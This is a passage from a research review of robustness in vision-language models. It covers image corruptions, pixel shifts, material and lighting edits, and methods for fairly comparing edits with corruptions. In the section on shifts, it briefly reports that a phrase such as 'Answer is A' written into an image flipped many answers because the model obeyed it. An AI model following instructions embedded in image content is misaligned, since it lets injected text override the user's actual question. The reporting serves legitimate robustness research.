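A mild version of one corruption can do more harm than a strong version of another, which is not very surprising because "mild" and "strong" have no common scale across corruptions. Within a single corruption on MMBench, severity predicts the damage fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.71. On MMMU-Pro the correlation is only 0.34, but most drops there are so small that different answers to a few questions can reverse their order.

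Glass blur is an exception. For the Qwen models, the drop shrinks from 7.0 points at low severity to 5.6 and then 4.1 as severity increases. The published settings list only the blur width as increasing, so the heavier smoothing may partly hide the scrambled pixels. This is a guess, but it would explain why the mildest version does the most harm.

Reasoning before answering did not make the Qwen models more robust. On MMBench, the two reasoning versions lost an average of 1.8 and 3.0 points across all settings, compared with about 1.9 and 2.5 for the direct versions. On MMMU-Pro, the larger reasoning model answered 50.0% of questions correctly with clean images, compared with 35.2% for its direct version, so it had more correct answers to lose. Its worst drop was 23.1 points, compared with 9.0 for the direct version.

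Accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to robustness. Qwen3-VL-8B is more accurate than the 4B version on MMBench but loses a larger share of its visual gain. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test of 14 corruptions on seven benchmarks, in which accuracy and robustness were also only weakly correlated.

### Sorting the corruptions

A "spatial" corruption can change the global layout (the positions and outlines of the objects) or disturb the local arrangement (which pixels lie next to which). The table sorts some of the corruptions in *VLM-RobustBench* this way. Where the paper reports drops by model or by family, the table averages them over the nine models.

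| Corruption | Keeps global layout | Keeps local arrangement | Average drop on MMBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong darkening | yes | yes | 1.6 |
| Greyscale | yes | yes | 3.2 |
| Strong shot noise | yes | yes | 8.5 |
| Colour inversion | yes | yes | 10.1 |
| Strong solarising | yes | yes | 10.3 |
| Strong glass blur | yes | no | 5.7 |
| Mild glass blur | yes | no | 8.1 |
| Strong pixelation | yes | no | 9.4 |
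| Left-right flip | no | yes | 6.9 |
| Upside-down flip | no | yes | 10.3 |
| Strong zoom blur | no | no | 11.7 |
| Strong elastic transform | no | no | 25.3 |

The two corruptions that disturb both cause the largest drops. But the five that disturb neither cause drops of 1.6 to 10.3 points, so leaving every pixel in place does not guarantee a small drop.

Some of these drops occur partly because the suite keeps the original answers even when a corruption changes the right one. Colour inversion turns a red mug cyan, but a model that correctly reports a cyan mug gets no credit. Solarising can cause the same problem, though it inverts only the brighter parts of the picture. A left-right flip changes which object is left of the kettle, and it also reverses any printed words. The two MMBench categories with the largest average drops, about 5.3 points each, cover image style and attribute comparison,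 where a corruption can easily change the right answer. Saxena and colleagues interpret the loss from inversion as a sign that perception depends on absolute colours. That may be true, but the same loss would appear if the models saw the new colours perfectly.

Shot noise, the grain that a camera sensor produces in poor light, rarely changes the right answer, although it can make the answer harder to see. At full noise strength, Gemma lost 12.9 points and the InternVL models 12.4, but the Qwen models lost only 5.1 and the Molmo models 5.6. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), strong noise lowered an older LLaVA model's score from 61.9% to 57.4% on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. A change in training reduced that loss from 4.5 points to 3.1. How well a VLM tolerates noise thus depends on the model family and on its training.

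"Spatially fragile" is also too broad because some spatial changes do relatively little harm. Rotating, shearing or tilting a picture moves every object in it, but none of these three corruptions appears in Saxena and colleagues' MMBench lists, which give the five most harmful corruptions for each of the nine models at each severity. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the fifth corruption on the high-severity list lowers its score by 5.7 points, so a 30-degree rotation lowers it by no more than that.

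The paper classes nine corruptions, including rotation, as spatial or resampling. They make up 20% of the settings but 65.5% of the 58 cases in which a model lost more than 10 points on MMBench. The main contributors are upsampling, the elastic transform and zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards the scene. This suggests that the large losses come more from distortion within small regions than from changes in where things are.

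The table omits upsampling, the worst corruption for all nine models on MMBench, because it is unclear what it does to the picture. The paper specifies only a scale factor, which is six at full strength. Enlarging an image adds no distortion beyond some softness, and a model that shrinks it again should see almost the original. If the program instead cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size, only a thirty-sixth of the scene would remain, and many of the questions would be unanswerable. Saxena and colleagues attribute the loss to artefacts of interpolation, which fills in the new pixels. But the models lost similar amounts, between 26.3 and 33.9 points, which missing content would also produce. The 70% loss in the Molmo example comes from this corruption, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration of the formula than as a measure of how fragile Molmo is.

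### Shifts of a few pixels

Much milder alterations can also change a model's answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contained two monarch butterflies, and the model output "yes". When they shifted the image two pixels to the left, wrapping the strip cut from the left edge round to the right, the output changed to "no".

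They then applied 27 alterations to each image in several question sets. Most were small: shifts, borders or crops of up to 16 pixels, and shrinking to 90%. The others were rotations of 30 degrees and short texts written across the picture. On NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two photographs that have different answers, a single alteration changed 4% to 9% of the answers, depending on the model. For 23% to 52% of the images, at least one alteration changed the answer.

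The closed models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did no better with shifts. A shift changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's. Both models are now old, so these figures may not apply to current models.

On SEED-Bench, another general question set, at least one shift changed the answer for 16% of images when the question asked what an object was, 22% when it asked about an object's attributes, 26% for location and 31% for counting. The lower rate for recognition does not yet show that it is a separate and sturdier ability, because models change their answers more often on harder questions, and counting is hard for them even on clean images.

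Wani and colleagues used a very similar set of alterations on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. Shifting the images flipped 6.2% of its answers on SEED-Bench, shrinking them flipped 7.9% and rotating them flipped 12.2%. Because rotating or shifting an image can change the right answer to a question about position, they also tested 100 GQA images with photometric corruptions, which alter pixel values without moving objects. Gaussian blur flipped 8.0% of the answers, light JPEG compression 7.4%, motion blur 4.3% and noise 2.9%. Changes in brightness and contrast flipped at most 1.8%. They conclude that most of these corruptions flip answers about as often as small geometric changes do.

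Text added to the image had the largest effect in both studies' overall results for their main Qwen models on SEED-Bench or NaturalBench. When Wani and colleagues added a phrase such as "Answer is A", 19.2% of answers flipped, compared with 6.4% for random letters of the same size and 4.3% for an empty box. The model treated the phrase as an instruction, so averaging results for text overlays with those for blur and noise mixes two unrelated weaknesses.

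Wani and colleagues also have a measurement that bears on the patch hypothesis. They compared each visual token with its neighbours by adding up the squared differences over all adjacent pairs:

E = Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the lists of numbers that represent two neighbouring patches. If an alteration breaks up the local structure of the picture, E should change, and it should change most when the answer flips. Shifts raised E by an average of 10.3 over all images and 15.3 over images whose answer flipped. This is the expected direction, but the values vary so widely from image to image, with a standard deviation of about 68, that the difference says little about any one answer. For rotation, the change was actually slightly smaller when the answer flipped. So disturbed local structure may contribute to wrong answers, but this measure does not show that it causes them.

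### Does it matter whether one counts flips or accuracy?

Saxena and colleagues report that VLMs mostly tolerate photometric corruptions, while Wani and colleagues report that such corruptions flip answers about as often as geometric ones. The first result is based mainly on accuracy and the second on how often answers flip, so the different measures could explain part of the disagreement.

The choice of measure certainly matters for small shifts. In the experiment by Wani and colleagues, shifting the image changed 6.2% of answers but lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Rotation changed 12.2% of answers but lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, which fits its absence from *VLM-RobustBench*'s lists of the most harmful corruptions on MMBench. Reporting only accuracy drops would make both alterations look nearly harmless.

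Rosenfeld and colleagues provide a likely reason for this. On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the original questions correctly. It was right on 88% of the questions for which no visual alteration changed its answer, which made up 71% of the total. This implies an accuracy of about 56% on the rest, close to guessing between two options. When a model is almost guessing, a changed answer corrects an error nearly as often as it introduces one. However, uncertainty does not explain every case. In the butterfly example, the model's probability for "yes" swung widely from one shift to the next instead of staying near one half.

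Earlier work on image classifiers made the same distinction. Alongside ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P from short sequences of nearly identical frames and counted how often a classifier's answer changed from one frame to the next. They found that the two kinds of robustness "track distinct concepts", so a classifier could do well on one and poorly on the other.

The gap between spatial and photometric corruptions also appears in the share of answers that go from right to wrong, which Saxena and colleagues report for MMBench. Depending on the model, this share is 26% to 32% for the strong elastic transform, 8% to 14% for mild glass blur, 3% to 7% for strong darkening and 1% to 4% for strong JPEG compression. The four corruptions rank in the same order by accuracy loss.

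The two papers differ more in how strong the alterations are. Wani and colleagues compare photometric corruptions with shifts of at most 16 pixels and a slight change of scale, both mild compared with the strongest geometric distortions in *VLM-RobustBench*. A little blur could well do about as much harm as a small shift, and an extreme elastic transform could well do far more harm than extreme darkness. Both papers also find that brightness matters little.

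The results on JPEG compression are harder to reconcile. In *VLM-RobustBench*, heavy compression at quality 20 made the Qwen models' answers switch between right and wrong, in either direction, on only about 2.5% of questions. Wani and colleagues used much lighter compression, at quality 70, and saw 7.4% of answers change. Their count includes changes from one wrong answer to another, but that could explain the difference only if such changes were common. They also used a smaller model and a different set of questions, either of which could have affected the result. Their sample is small too, and if the rate rests on about 100 answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. The choice of measure therefore explains why small shifts look serious in one paper and would look harmless in the other, but it does not settle how much compression matters.

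A direct comparison would run the same models on the same questions, with mild and strong versions of both kinds of corruption, and report both measures. It should also test the patch hypothesis. If the patch grid is the problem, moving a picture by exactly one patch should flip fewer answers than moving it by half a patch, because a one-patch shift leaves the contents of most patches unchanged.

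### Where in the model the damage appears

The accuracy drops and flip rates above all come from the model's final answer. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, measured the effect of corruption at successive stages. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the object's name from the model's internal numbers at the visual encoder's output and again after the projection that prepares the visual tokens for the language model. They then compared the probes' accuracy with that of the final answer.

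The images came from Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of common objects, and the task was to name the central object from a list. The corruptions were four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean images and the average percentage accuracy on corrupted ones.

| Model | After the encoder | After the projection | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
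| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 38.0 → 38.2 |

In every model, the written answer loses the least accuracy, and BLIP-2's improves slightly. But BLIP-2 named only 38% of the objects correctly on clean images, although the probe recovered the right name from the encoder's output 98% of the time. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the answers only appear robust. Much of the visual information never reaches them, so losing it to corruption makes little difference.

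This is a good reason to be wary of any small accuracy drop, including one after a generative edit. The model may have coped with the change, or its answer may not have depended much on the part of the image that changed. Visual gain helps distinguish these cases because it is zero for a model that ignores the image, but it cannot show which details of the image the model uses.

If the probes behind the stage-by-stage figures were trained only on clean images, they may fail on corrupted ones because the model's internal values have shifted, even if a different probe could still identify the object from those values. The results are also limited to models from 2024 or earlier. Here too, Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-NEXT's written answers, from 94.1% to 83.0%, while motion blur lowered it only to 90.5%.

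Two further experiments in the paper come close to separating layout from appearance. In the first, Chandhok and colleagues cut each photograph from COCO, another common image set, into a four-by-four grid and shuffled the tiles. This destroys the global layout but leaves most textures and small details intact. The accuracy of the written answers fell by 2.3 points for LLaVA-NEXT and 1.6 for LLaVA-1.5. In the second, they reduced each original photograph to a drawing of its edges, which keeps the outlines but removes colour and texture. Accuracy fell by 15.1 points for LLaVA-NEXT and 14.9 for LLaVA-1.5.

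When these models named an object, their accuracy depended more on its surface than on a correct layout. The result also fits the patch hypothesis, because each shuffled tile contains many intact encoder patches. Chandhok and colleagues go further and conclude that VLMs rely on texture over shape. The comparison between shuffled images and edge drawings is not quite fair, since one tile can hold a whole face or wheel with its shape intact, and edge drawings are unusual pictures as well as lacking texture. Shuffling would also have reduced accuracy far more on a question about what stands left of the kettle.

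### What corruptions cannot test

An edge drawing changes how every object looks, but not to a look the object could have in a photograph. The same is true of nearly every corruption in a corruption suite. Adding noise to an image of a ceramic mug doesn't make the mug look like it is made of a different material. Rotating all the hues may turn a red mug green, but it also recolours the counter, the wall and any hand holding the mug.

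Even the corruptions named after real conditions are only rough imitations. Darkening divides every pixel by the same number, so it dims a lamp as much as the corner behind it. At night, the lamp would be the brightest thing in the room, with highlights on the kettle and long shadows on the counter. A high score on darkened photographs therefore does not show that a model can handle a night scene. Similarly, ImageNet-C generates fog with a fixed mathematical procedure that ignores distance, although real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

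Pixel-level corruptions also make images difficult in a different way from changes in appearance. Blur and noise remove visual evidence, so a mug becomes harder to make out, even for a person. A well-made picture of a wooden mug shows the mug clearly, but in an unusual material. A model could handle blur and noise well and still have learned that mugs are shiny and smooth, or it could recognize wooden mugs but fail when the picture is grainy. Only studies that test the same models on both kinds of alteration can compare them.

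Corruptions are especially weak tests of attribute grounding. They alter pixels regardless of which object the pixels belong to, so they cannot swap the colours of a silver kettle and a red mug. A model that calls the kettle silver because most kettles are silver will be right on the clean photograph and still right when noise has almost hidden the kettle. It will therefore look more robust than a model that relies on the colour in the image.

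## Results with edited materials, textures and lighting

A model's ability to handle a change of material depends partly on whether it recognises objects by their outline or their surface. Researchers first measured this using images that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another.

### When shape and texture disagree

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The standard set has 1,280 of these images, which a style-transfer program made from ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories. In 80 of them both cues come from the same category, so testers leave those out. The "shape bias" counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

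shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, has a shape bias of 22%, while people average 96%. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the same images to VLMs and asked them to choose among the 16 categories. The VLMs' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, with an average of 61.6%. On average, 78.9% of their answers matched either the shape or the texture. A model with exactly these averages would name the shape on about 49% of images, the texture on 30%, and neither on 21%.

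Gavrikov and colleagues also changed the wording of the prompt, which moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. Instructions also affect people, whose shape bias fell to about 70% in an earlier experiment when the researchers told them to ignore shape. The VLMs rarely treated the image as ambiguous. LLaVA-NeXT 7B put nearly all its probability on one option, and its two most likely options were the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of images.

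A cue-conflict image combines one object's shape with another's texture, so it has no single correct answer, and a model that answers by texture has not failed at recognition in the usual sense. Shape bias is also a poor guide to how a model will handle a wooden mug. Elephant skin is evidence for "elephant", which is one of the answer options, but wood is not evidence for any particular alternative to "mug", so a model that relies heavily on texture might still answer correctly.

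### Images chosen because models fail on them

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested objects with unusual surfaces that did not belong to another category of object. The researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures from prompts such as "A backpack made of leather", combining 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. CLIP recognised about 94% of the objects with new textures or materials, compared with 75% of those in ordinary ImageNet photographs. Unusual surfaces alone caused it little trouble, perhaps because generated pictures tend to show one clear object.

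To make the test harder, the team kept only images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 had all got wrong. People then removed images in which the object was unrecognisable. Of the 4,835 remaining images, 573 had unusual materials, 498 had unusual textures, and the rest had unusual backgrounds. The VLMs chose between the correct category and the wrong one that CLIP had rated highest, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

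| Model | ImageNet | New textures | New materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 85.8% | 46.7% | 54.1% |

People could identify the objects, so these are recognition failures. But much of the drop is probably due to the selection, which kept only images that other models got wrong. When the team selected ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way, MiniGPT-4 scored 65.2% on them, compared with 72.0% on *ImageNet-D* as a whole, and the original LLaVA scored 41.4%, compared with 49.7%.

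The two newer LLaVA models were at a particular disadvantage. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, both use the version of CLIP that takes images 336 pixels wide, which was one of the four models that selected the images, so their own encoder had already failed on every item. *ImageNet-D* shows that VLMs share some of CLIP's errors. But the generator made each picture from scratch, so there are no originals to compare with, and the dataset can't show how much accuracy a model loses when only the material changes.

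### The same shape with a new surface

More recent work keeps an object's shape and changes its surface. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models a reference object and three candidates, and asked which candidate had the same shape. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. For computer-rendered 3D objects, they could change the material, orientation and surroundings separately.

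When only the material changed, the VLMs matched 88% to 98% of the objects correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 98%, the same as people. Matching was harder when only the orientation changed, with o4-mini scoring 93% and GPT-4o 89%, compared with 98% and 96% when only the material changed. Changing the surface of a familiar kind of 3D object therefore had little effect on accuracy. When material, orientation and surroundings all changed together, o4-mini scored 88% and people scored 97%.

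Eppel and colleagues tested flat shapes by cutting irregular patches out of photographs and filling the patches and their backgrounds with new colours or textures. Most of the shapes resemble nothing in particular. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 97% of the shapes with plain colours and no rotation, 78% with random textures, and 58% with both random textures and rotation. People made essentially no errors in any of these conditions.

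Part of the difficulty may be finding the outline, because when both the shape and the background have a busy texture, only the change in pattern marks the edge. Gemini did somewhat better, at 85%, when the shape was solid black on a textured background. In these errors the model failed to recognise the shape, but that does not necessarily mean it prefers texture to shape.

Another experiment suggests that the models partly work from a rough verbal description. One model described each shape separately in words, and a second model chose the match from the descriptions alone. This gave Gemini 68% on the textured and rotated shapes, compared with 58% when it looked at all the panels together. Eppel and colleagues found that a model may describe a shape as "bulky" with one texture but use different words with another, so the two no longer seem to match. Naming also helped. With the same textures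 and rotation, Gemini matched 77% of outlines that came from recognisable objects such as cars and chairs.

The team also asked the reverse question: which candidate had the same material as the reference? GPT-4o was right 91% of the time when both the object and its surroundings changed, close to the human score of 93%. Flat textures were again harder for some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 94% of textures when they filled identical shapes on a black background, but only 72% when another texture filled the background. People scored 99% in both cases.

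The models' explanations sometimes mixed features of the background with features of the target. If those explanations are accurate, some of these errors are grounding errors. But a model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer, and a busy background could instead have made the target texture harder to judge.

### Changing the light and surfaces in real scenes

Rendered objects and cut-out shapes are much simpler than the scenes in which people use VLMs. *RoboStressBench*, by Wu and colleagues, uses photographs of places where a robot might work, such as tabletops and rooms. Its 7,183 examples include 2,596 that come from generative edits by Gemini-3-Pro-Image or Qwen-Image-Edit. Six trained annotators worked on the benchmark, and people checked every edit to confirm that the intended change was visible, the question still made sense and the answer was correct.

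Some edits preserve the layout. One lighting instruction is to add a bright, overexposed patch to a foreground surface, and one material instruction is to cover a plain surface with a dense pattern. Other edits change the layout by adding objects. The clutter edits place them around the target, and one edit for deformable objects puts a crumpled white cloth on the table.

After the images were edited, accuracy on the same questions fell from 51.0% to 35.5% for the Qwen3-VL models, from 53.5% to 36.8% for Qwen3.5, and from 64.3% to 40.1% for Qwen3.6. The Qwen3.6 family lost the most but remained the most accurate. Its lead over Qwen3-VL shrank from 13.3 points to 4.6.

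Wu and colleagues report these drops by model family, not by kind of edit, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from light and materials and how much from clutter. They also score separate kinds of difficulty, but those scores cover the whole benchmark, including unedited photographs, and there are no scores from before the edits for comparison. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scored 66.4% on scenes with complex textures, 60.1% on scenes that were too dark overall, 46.3% on scenes with misleading reflections and 27.6% on scenes with stacked objects. These groups contain different images and tasks, so stacked objects might have been hard for this model even in an easy-to-see version of the scene.

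The scoring may also exaggerate the paired drops. About 61% of the benchmark tests whether the model can locate something with a point or a box. In the main results, a box counts as correct only if its overlap (IoU) with the reference box is at least 0.95. If the scene shifts 3 pixels sideways, a perfectly placed box 100 pixels square has an overlap of only 97/103, or 0.94, with the old label and is marked wrong. The threshold is hard to meet. GPT-5.5 reached an overlap of at least 0.50 on 80.3% of its boxes, but at least 0.95 on only 15.0%.

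Most items in the paired set seem to ask for a location, which would explain why the InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 models answer only 10% to 12% of the paired originals correctly. These models answer 63% to 68% of multiple-choice questions about spatial relations correctly, but almost none of their boxes meet the 0.95 threshold. If the paired comparison used the same threshold, a slight shift introduced by the editor could be counted as a model error. Annotators relabelled misaligned images, but they could easily have missed a shift of 3 pixels.

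Another experiment suggests that some of the failures are real. Wu and colleagues had a small Qwen model identify what made each image difficult, then used Qwen-Image-Edit to repair the image, for example by brightening a dark scene. The model's accuracy rose from 43.2% on the difficult images to 48.9% on the repaired ones, which suggests that poor visibility had caused some of its errors. However, the repairs also included cropping and zooming, and some altered details that mattered to the question, turning right answers into wrong ones.

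The paired drops therefore seem to reflect both failures to find or recognise things and some doubtful labels. They provide little evidence about attributes, since only 633 questions in the whole benchmark concern an object's state.

### Scoring recognition pixel by pixel

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* separates appearance edits from geometry edits. Yin and colleagues changed the colour or material of the largest object in each photograph, or the weather or style of the whole picture. In other versions, they shrank or moved the object. They then tested 13 segmentation models, which assign a category to every pixel. Several of these models build on CLIP and accept any category name as text, which makes them the closest of the 13 to VLMs, although none can answer questions.

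The appearance edits aim to keep outlines fixed, so evaluators can use the original masks to locate recognition errors. If a model labels half of a wooden bus as background, that half counts as an error. Each category's score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the model's region and the mask, and the mean IoU is the average of these scores over all categories.

The team made two sets, Pascal-EA and COCO-EA. As a control, each includes reconstructions, made by passing the photograph through the editor with its description unchanged. The table shows the mean IoU, averaged over the 13 models.

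| Version | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| Reconstruction | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| New colour | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| New material | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| New weather | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| New style | 76.2 | 35.6 |

Reconstruction lowered the score by about 1 point, so passing an image through the editor did little harm by itself. On Pascal-EA, a new material lowered the score by a further 23.2 points, compared with 2.7 for a new colour. Yin and colleagues conclude that all the models are more vulnerable to changes of material than to any other change of appearance. Their results support this on Pascal-EA, but on COCO-EA new weather and new styles both did more harm on average than new materials.

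The scoring may explain the difference between the two sets. The COCO labels include 80 object categories and 91 background categories, such as sky and grass. Changing one object's material leaves the background unchanged, so the unaffected categories keep the average up, whereas changing the weather or style affects the whole image. Pascal-EA has only 20 object categories, so a failure on the edited object lowers the average much more.

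Models that accept category names as text generally held up better. On Pascal-EA, the material edits lowered the score of one such model, CATSeg, from 93.7 to 77.9, and that of GCNet, an older convolutional network, from 75.5 to 43.1. Extra variety in training did not necessarily help. Training Mask2Former with AugMix, which mixes rotations, colour changes and other alterations into the training images, raised its score from 87.5 to 91.6 on the reconstructions but lowered it from 61.5 to 56.8 on the new materials.

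Shrinking or moving the object lowered the average score by only 1.5 to 3.3 points on Pascal-EA and 1.2 to 3.5 points on COCO-EA. For these edits the team scored only the object, so the starting scores were lower, at 72.8 on Pascal-EA and 23.6 on COCO-EA. On COCO-EA, the most harmful shrinking removed about 15% of the score, while a new material removed about 11%. Therefore, only the Pascal-EA results clearly support the claim that appearance matters more than size or position.

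None of these questions asks about an attribute, so the drops suggest that the models failed to recognise the objects or that the edits were poor. The reconstruction control can't rule out poor edits, because an editor may reproduce a bus well but still spoil it when changing its material to stone. Yin and colleagues note that changing an object's material to wood can also turn it brown. But new-colour edits reduced performance on Pascal-EA so little that unintended colour changes are unlikely to explain most of the drop from new materials.

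Changing an object's material can also make its label debatable. Seven of the 20 Pascal categories are people and animals, and a dog made of stone looks like a statue. The mask is still labeled "dog", but a model that treats the region as background isn't clearly wrong. The team removed images with front-facing people and animals because the editor distorted their faces, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Separate results for vehicles and furniture would show how much the problem affects the scores.

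The team used a separate segmentation model to measure the error at each pixel, and left out pixels where the error was more than twice or less than half the average for that category on real photographs. Like other automatic filters, this can remove hard surfaces along with bad edits, but it also removes very easy ones, so it isn't clear whether filtering makes the drop look larger or smaller.

Lighting remains largely untested in this benchmark. Yin and colleagues did try their method on street scenes, and measured the statistical distance between the set of edited images and a set of real photographs. Their night scenes were the least realistic, with a distance of 187, compared with 137 to 151 for fog, rain and snow. They suspect the underlying image generator handles brightness poorly.

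### Recolouring without an editor

A program that draws simple scenes from a list of shapes and colours can avoid these doubts because it computes each answer exactly. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, used such scenes to test Qwen2.5-VL-7B after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). They trained the model on 10,000 images for each of three tasks: adding two handwritten numbers, applying a logical rule to a row of zeros and ones, and checking whether all objects of the same shape in a picture have the same colour.

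For the two tasks with digits, the test turned every digit red. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 79.7% to 78.8% for addition and from 99.8% to 99.4% for the logical rule. For the task with shapes, the training images contained only red, yellow and blue objects, and the test images used other colours. Accuracy fell from 99.97% to 79.83%. Since the question is true or false, guessing would give about 50%.

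The difference may arise because comparing the shapes requires colour, while reading a digit does not. Chen, Vergari and Zhao also fine-tuned the same model to list each object's shape and colour, then used a separate program to apply the rule to the list. This system's score fell only from 100% to 98.1% on the new colours, which shows that they were not too hard for the model to see.

The 20-point drop therefore suggests a problem in getting from the picture to the answer. The model apparently learned a way of answering that worked for red, yellow and blue but didn't fully carry over to other colours. This explanation isn't certain, because the two versions were trained differently, and learning to answer directly could have weakened the model's ability to see unfamiliar colours.

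The 98.1% also measures correct final answers, not how many colours the model named correctly. If the model called every purple object "violet" or even "pink", the program could still identify which objects matched. In a related test with seven objects and familiar colours, a version without fine-tuning listed everything correctly in 62.4% of images but reached the right final answer in 92.2%.

Changing the layout lowered the fine-tuned Qwen model's accuracy more than changing the colours did. After training on pictures with three objects, the model's accuracy on the same task fell to 64.3% with five objects and 57.8% with seven. But InternVL3.5-8B still scored 95.3% and 97.7% after similar training. The team tested new colours only on the Qwen model, so the 20-point drop from new colours could also be specific to that model.

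### Stable answers from a model that always answers the same way

A simulator can also draw one state of the world in several visual styles. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* with short recordings of an agent moving through a small grid. A VLM judges whether the agent completed its task. Its verdict should stay the same when the visual style, the order of the labelled frames or the wording of the prompt changes. Each successful recording also has a counterpart in which a small change to the world makes the same actions fail, and the verdict should change accordingly.

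The matching failures are needed because a model's verdicts can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. GPT-5.4 always gave the same verdict whether it received the frames as one storyboard or as separate images, because it almost always answered that the agent had failed. It accepted only 6% of the successful recordings. Qwen3-32B accepted every success when given storyboards, but it also accepted every matching failure.

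GPT-4o was less consistent but more useful. It accepted 28% of the successes when the frames were shown as storyboards and 78% when they were shown as separate images. With separate images, it told 72% of the pairs apart. Based on the percentages, each model seems to have judged only about 18 pairs, so small differences between models mean little. These comparisons concern how the frames are arranged, not how surfaces look, but a model can also be consistent without being useful in any test whose edits preserve the correct answer. For example, a model that answers "mug" to every picture would show no drop in accuracy on the wooden mugs.

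## Edits and corruptions compared within the same study

Three Qwen3-VL models lost an average of 15.5 points after the generative edits that Wu and colleagues made to robot scenes, but only 7.0 points under the mild glass blur in the suite by Saxena and colleagues. This gap doesn't show that edits are harder for the models than blur, because the two tests differ in other ways, any of which could explain it. Most of the edited items seem to require a location as the answer, while the blurred items are multiple-choice questions about general images. Some edits also added clutter to the scene, and nobody matched the strength of the blur to that of the edits. To compare the two kinds of change, a tester has to apply both to the same images and ask the same questions.

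### Pairing the items

A tester might take 1,000 photographs with one question each and make two versions of each photograph, one with added noise and one with an edited material. Both versions should reach the model at the same size, because resizing alone can change answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that shrinking images to 90% changed 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on NaturalBench, but only 2% for LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5-Vision and InternVL. The tester can also add the noise to a no-change edit instead of the original photograph, so that both versions include the editor's side effects.

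Say the model answers 80% of the questions correctly with noise and 78% after the edit. The two accuracy drops then differ by 2 points, whatever the model scored on the originals. To judge whether this could be chance, the tester can ignore every item with the same result under both treatments and look at the rest. If 42 items were right only with noise and 22 were right only after the edit, McNemar's test gives

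z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (42 − 22) / √64 = 2.5

where b and c are the two counts. If the treatments were equally harmful, each of the 64 items would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, and a gap at least this large would occur about 1% of the time. Had the same accuracies come from two separate sets of 1,000 questions, z would be only about 1.1, and a gap of that size would occur more than a quarter of the time.

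### Matching severity

Almost any corruption, if strong enough, will harm a model's performance more than a given edit, so a fair comparison needs the edit and the corruption to be equally strong. Measures of strength include pixel distance (how much the pixel values change), feature distance (how far apart a vision encoder places the original and altered images), and human accuracy (how well people answer the same questions about the altered images).

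Pixel distance is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the red mug covers 4% of the photograph, and turning it to wood changes each of its pixels by 60 on a scale from 0 to 255. The root-mean-square change over the whole picture is

√(0.04 × 60²) = 12

Random noise with a standard deviation of 12 produces the same pixel distance as the change to the mug, but the noise is only a faint grain, while the mug looks completely different.

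The table extends the example to stronger noise. The feature distances, human accuracies and accuracy drops are invented.

| Version | Pixel distance | Feature distance | Human accuracy | Model's accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden mug | 12 | 0.30 | 98% | 6 |
| Weak noise | 12 | 0.10 | 99% | 2 |
| Medium noise | 25 | 0.20 | 98% | 6 |
| Strong noise | 40 | 0.30 | 95% | 11 |

The same model answers can lead to three different conclusions, depending on how the tester matches the edit to a level of noise. Matching by pixel distance pairs the wooden mug with weak noise, and the edit appears to do more harm. Matching by feature distance pairs it with strong noise, and the noise appears to do more harm. Matching by human accuracy pairs it with medium noise, and the two appear equally harmful.

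A similar reversal has happened in research on text. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tests models that find and repair wrong tokens in program code. It examines whether one model had merely learned to detect the kind of error used in its training, in which case its advantage should shrink as errors become less like those. Altered variable names differed most from the training errors when the difference was measured by rank, but altered operators differed most when it was measured by a ratio of probabilities. The first ordering counted against that explanation and the second supported it, so the paper treats neither as evidence.

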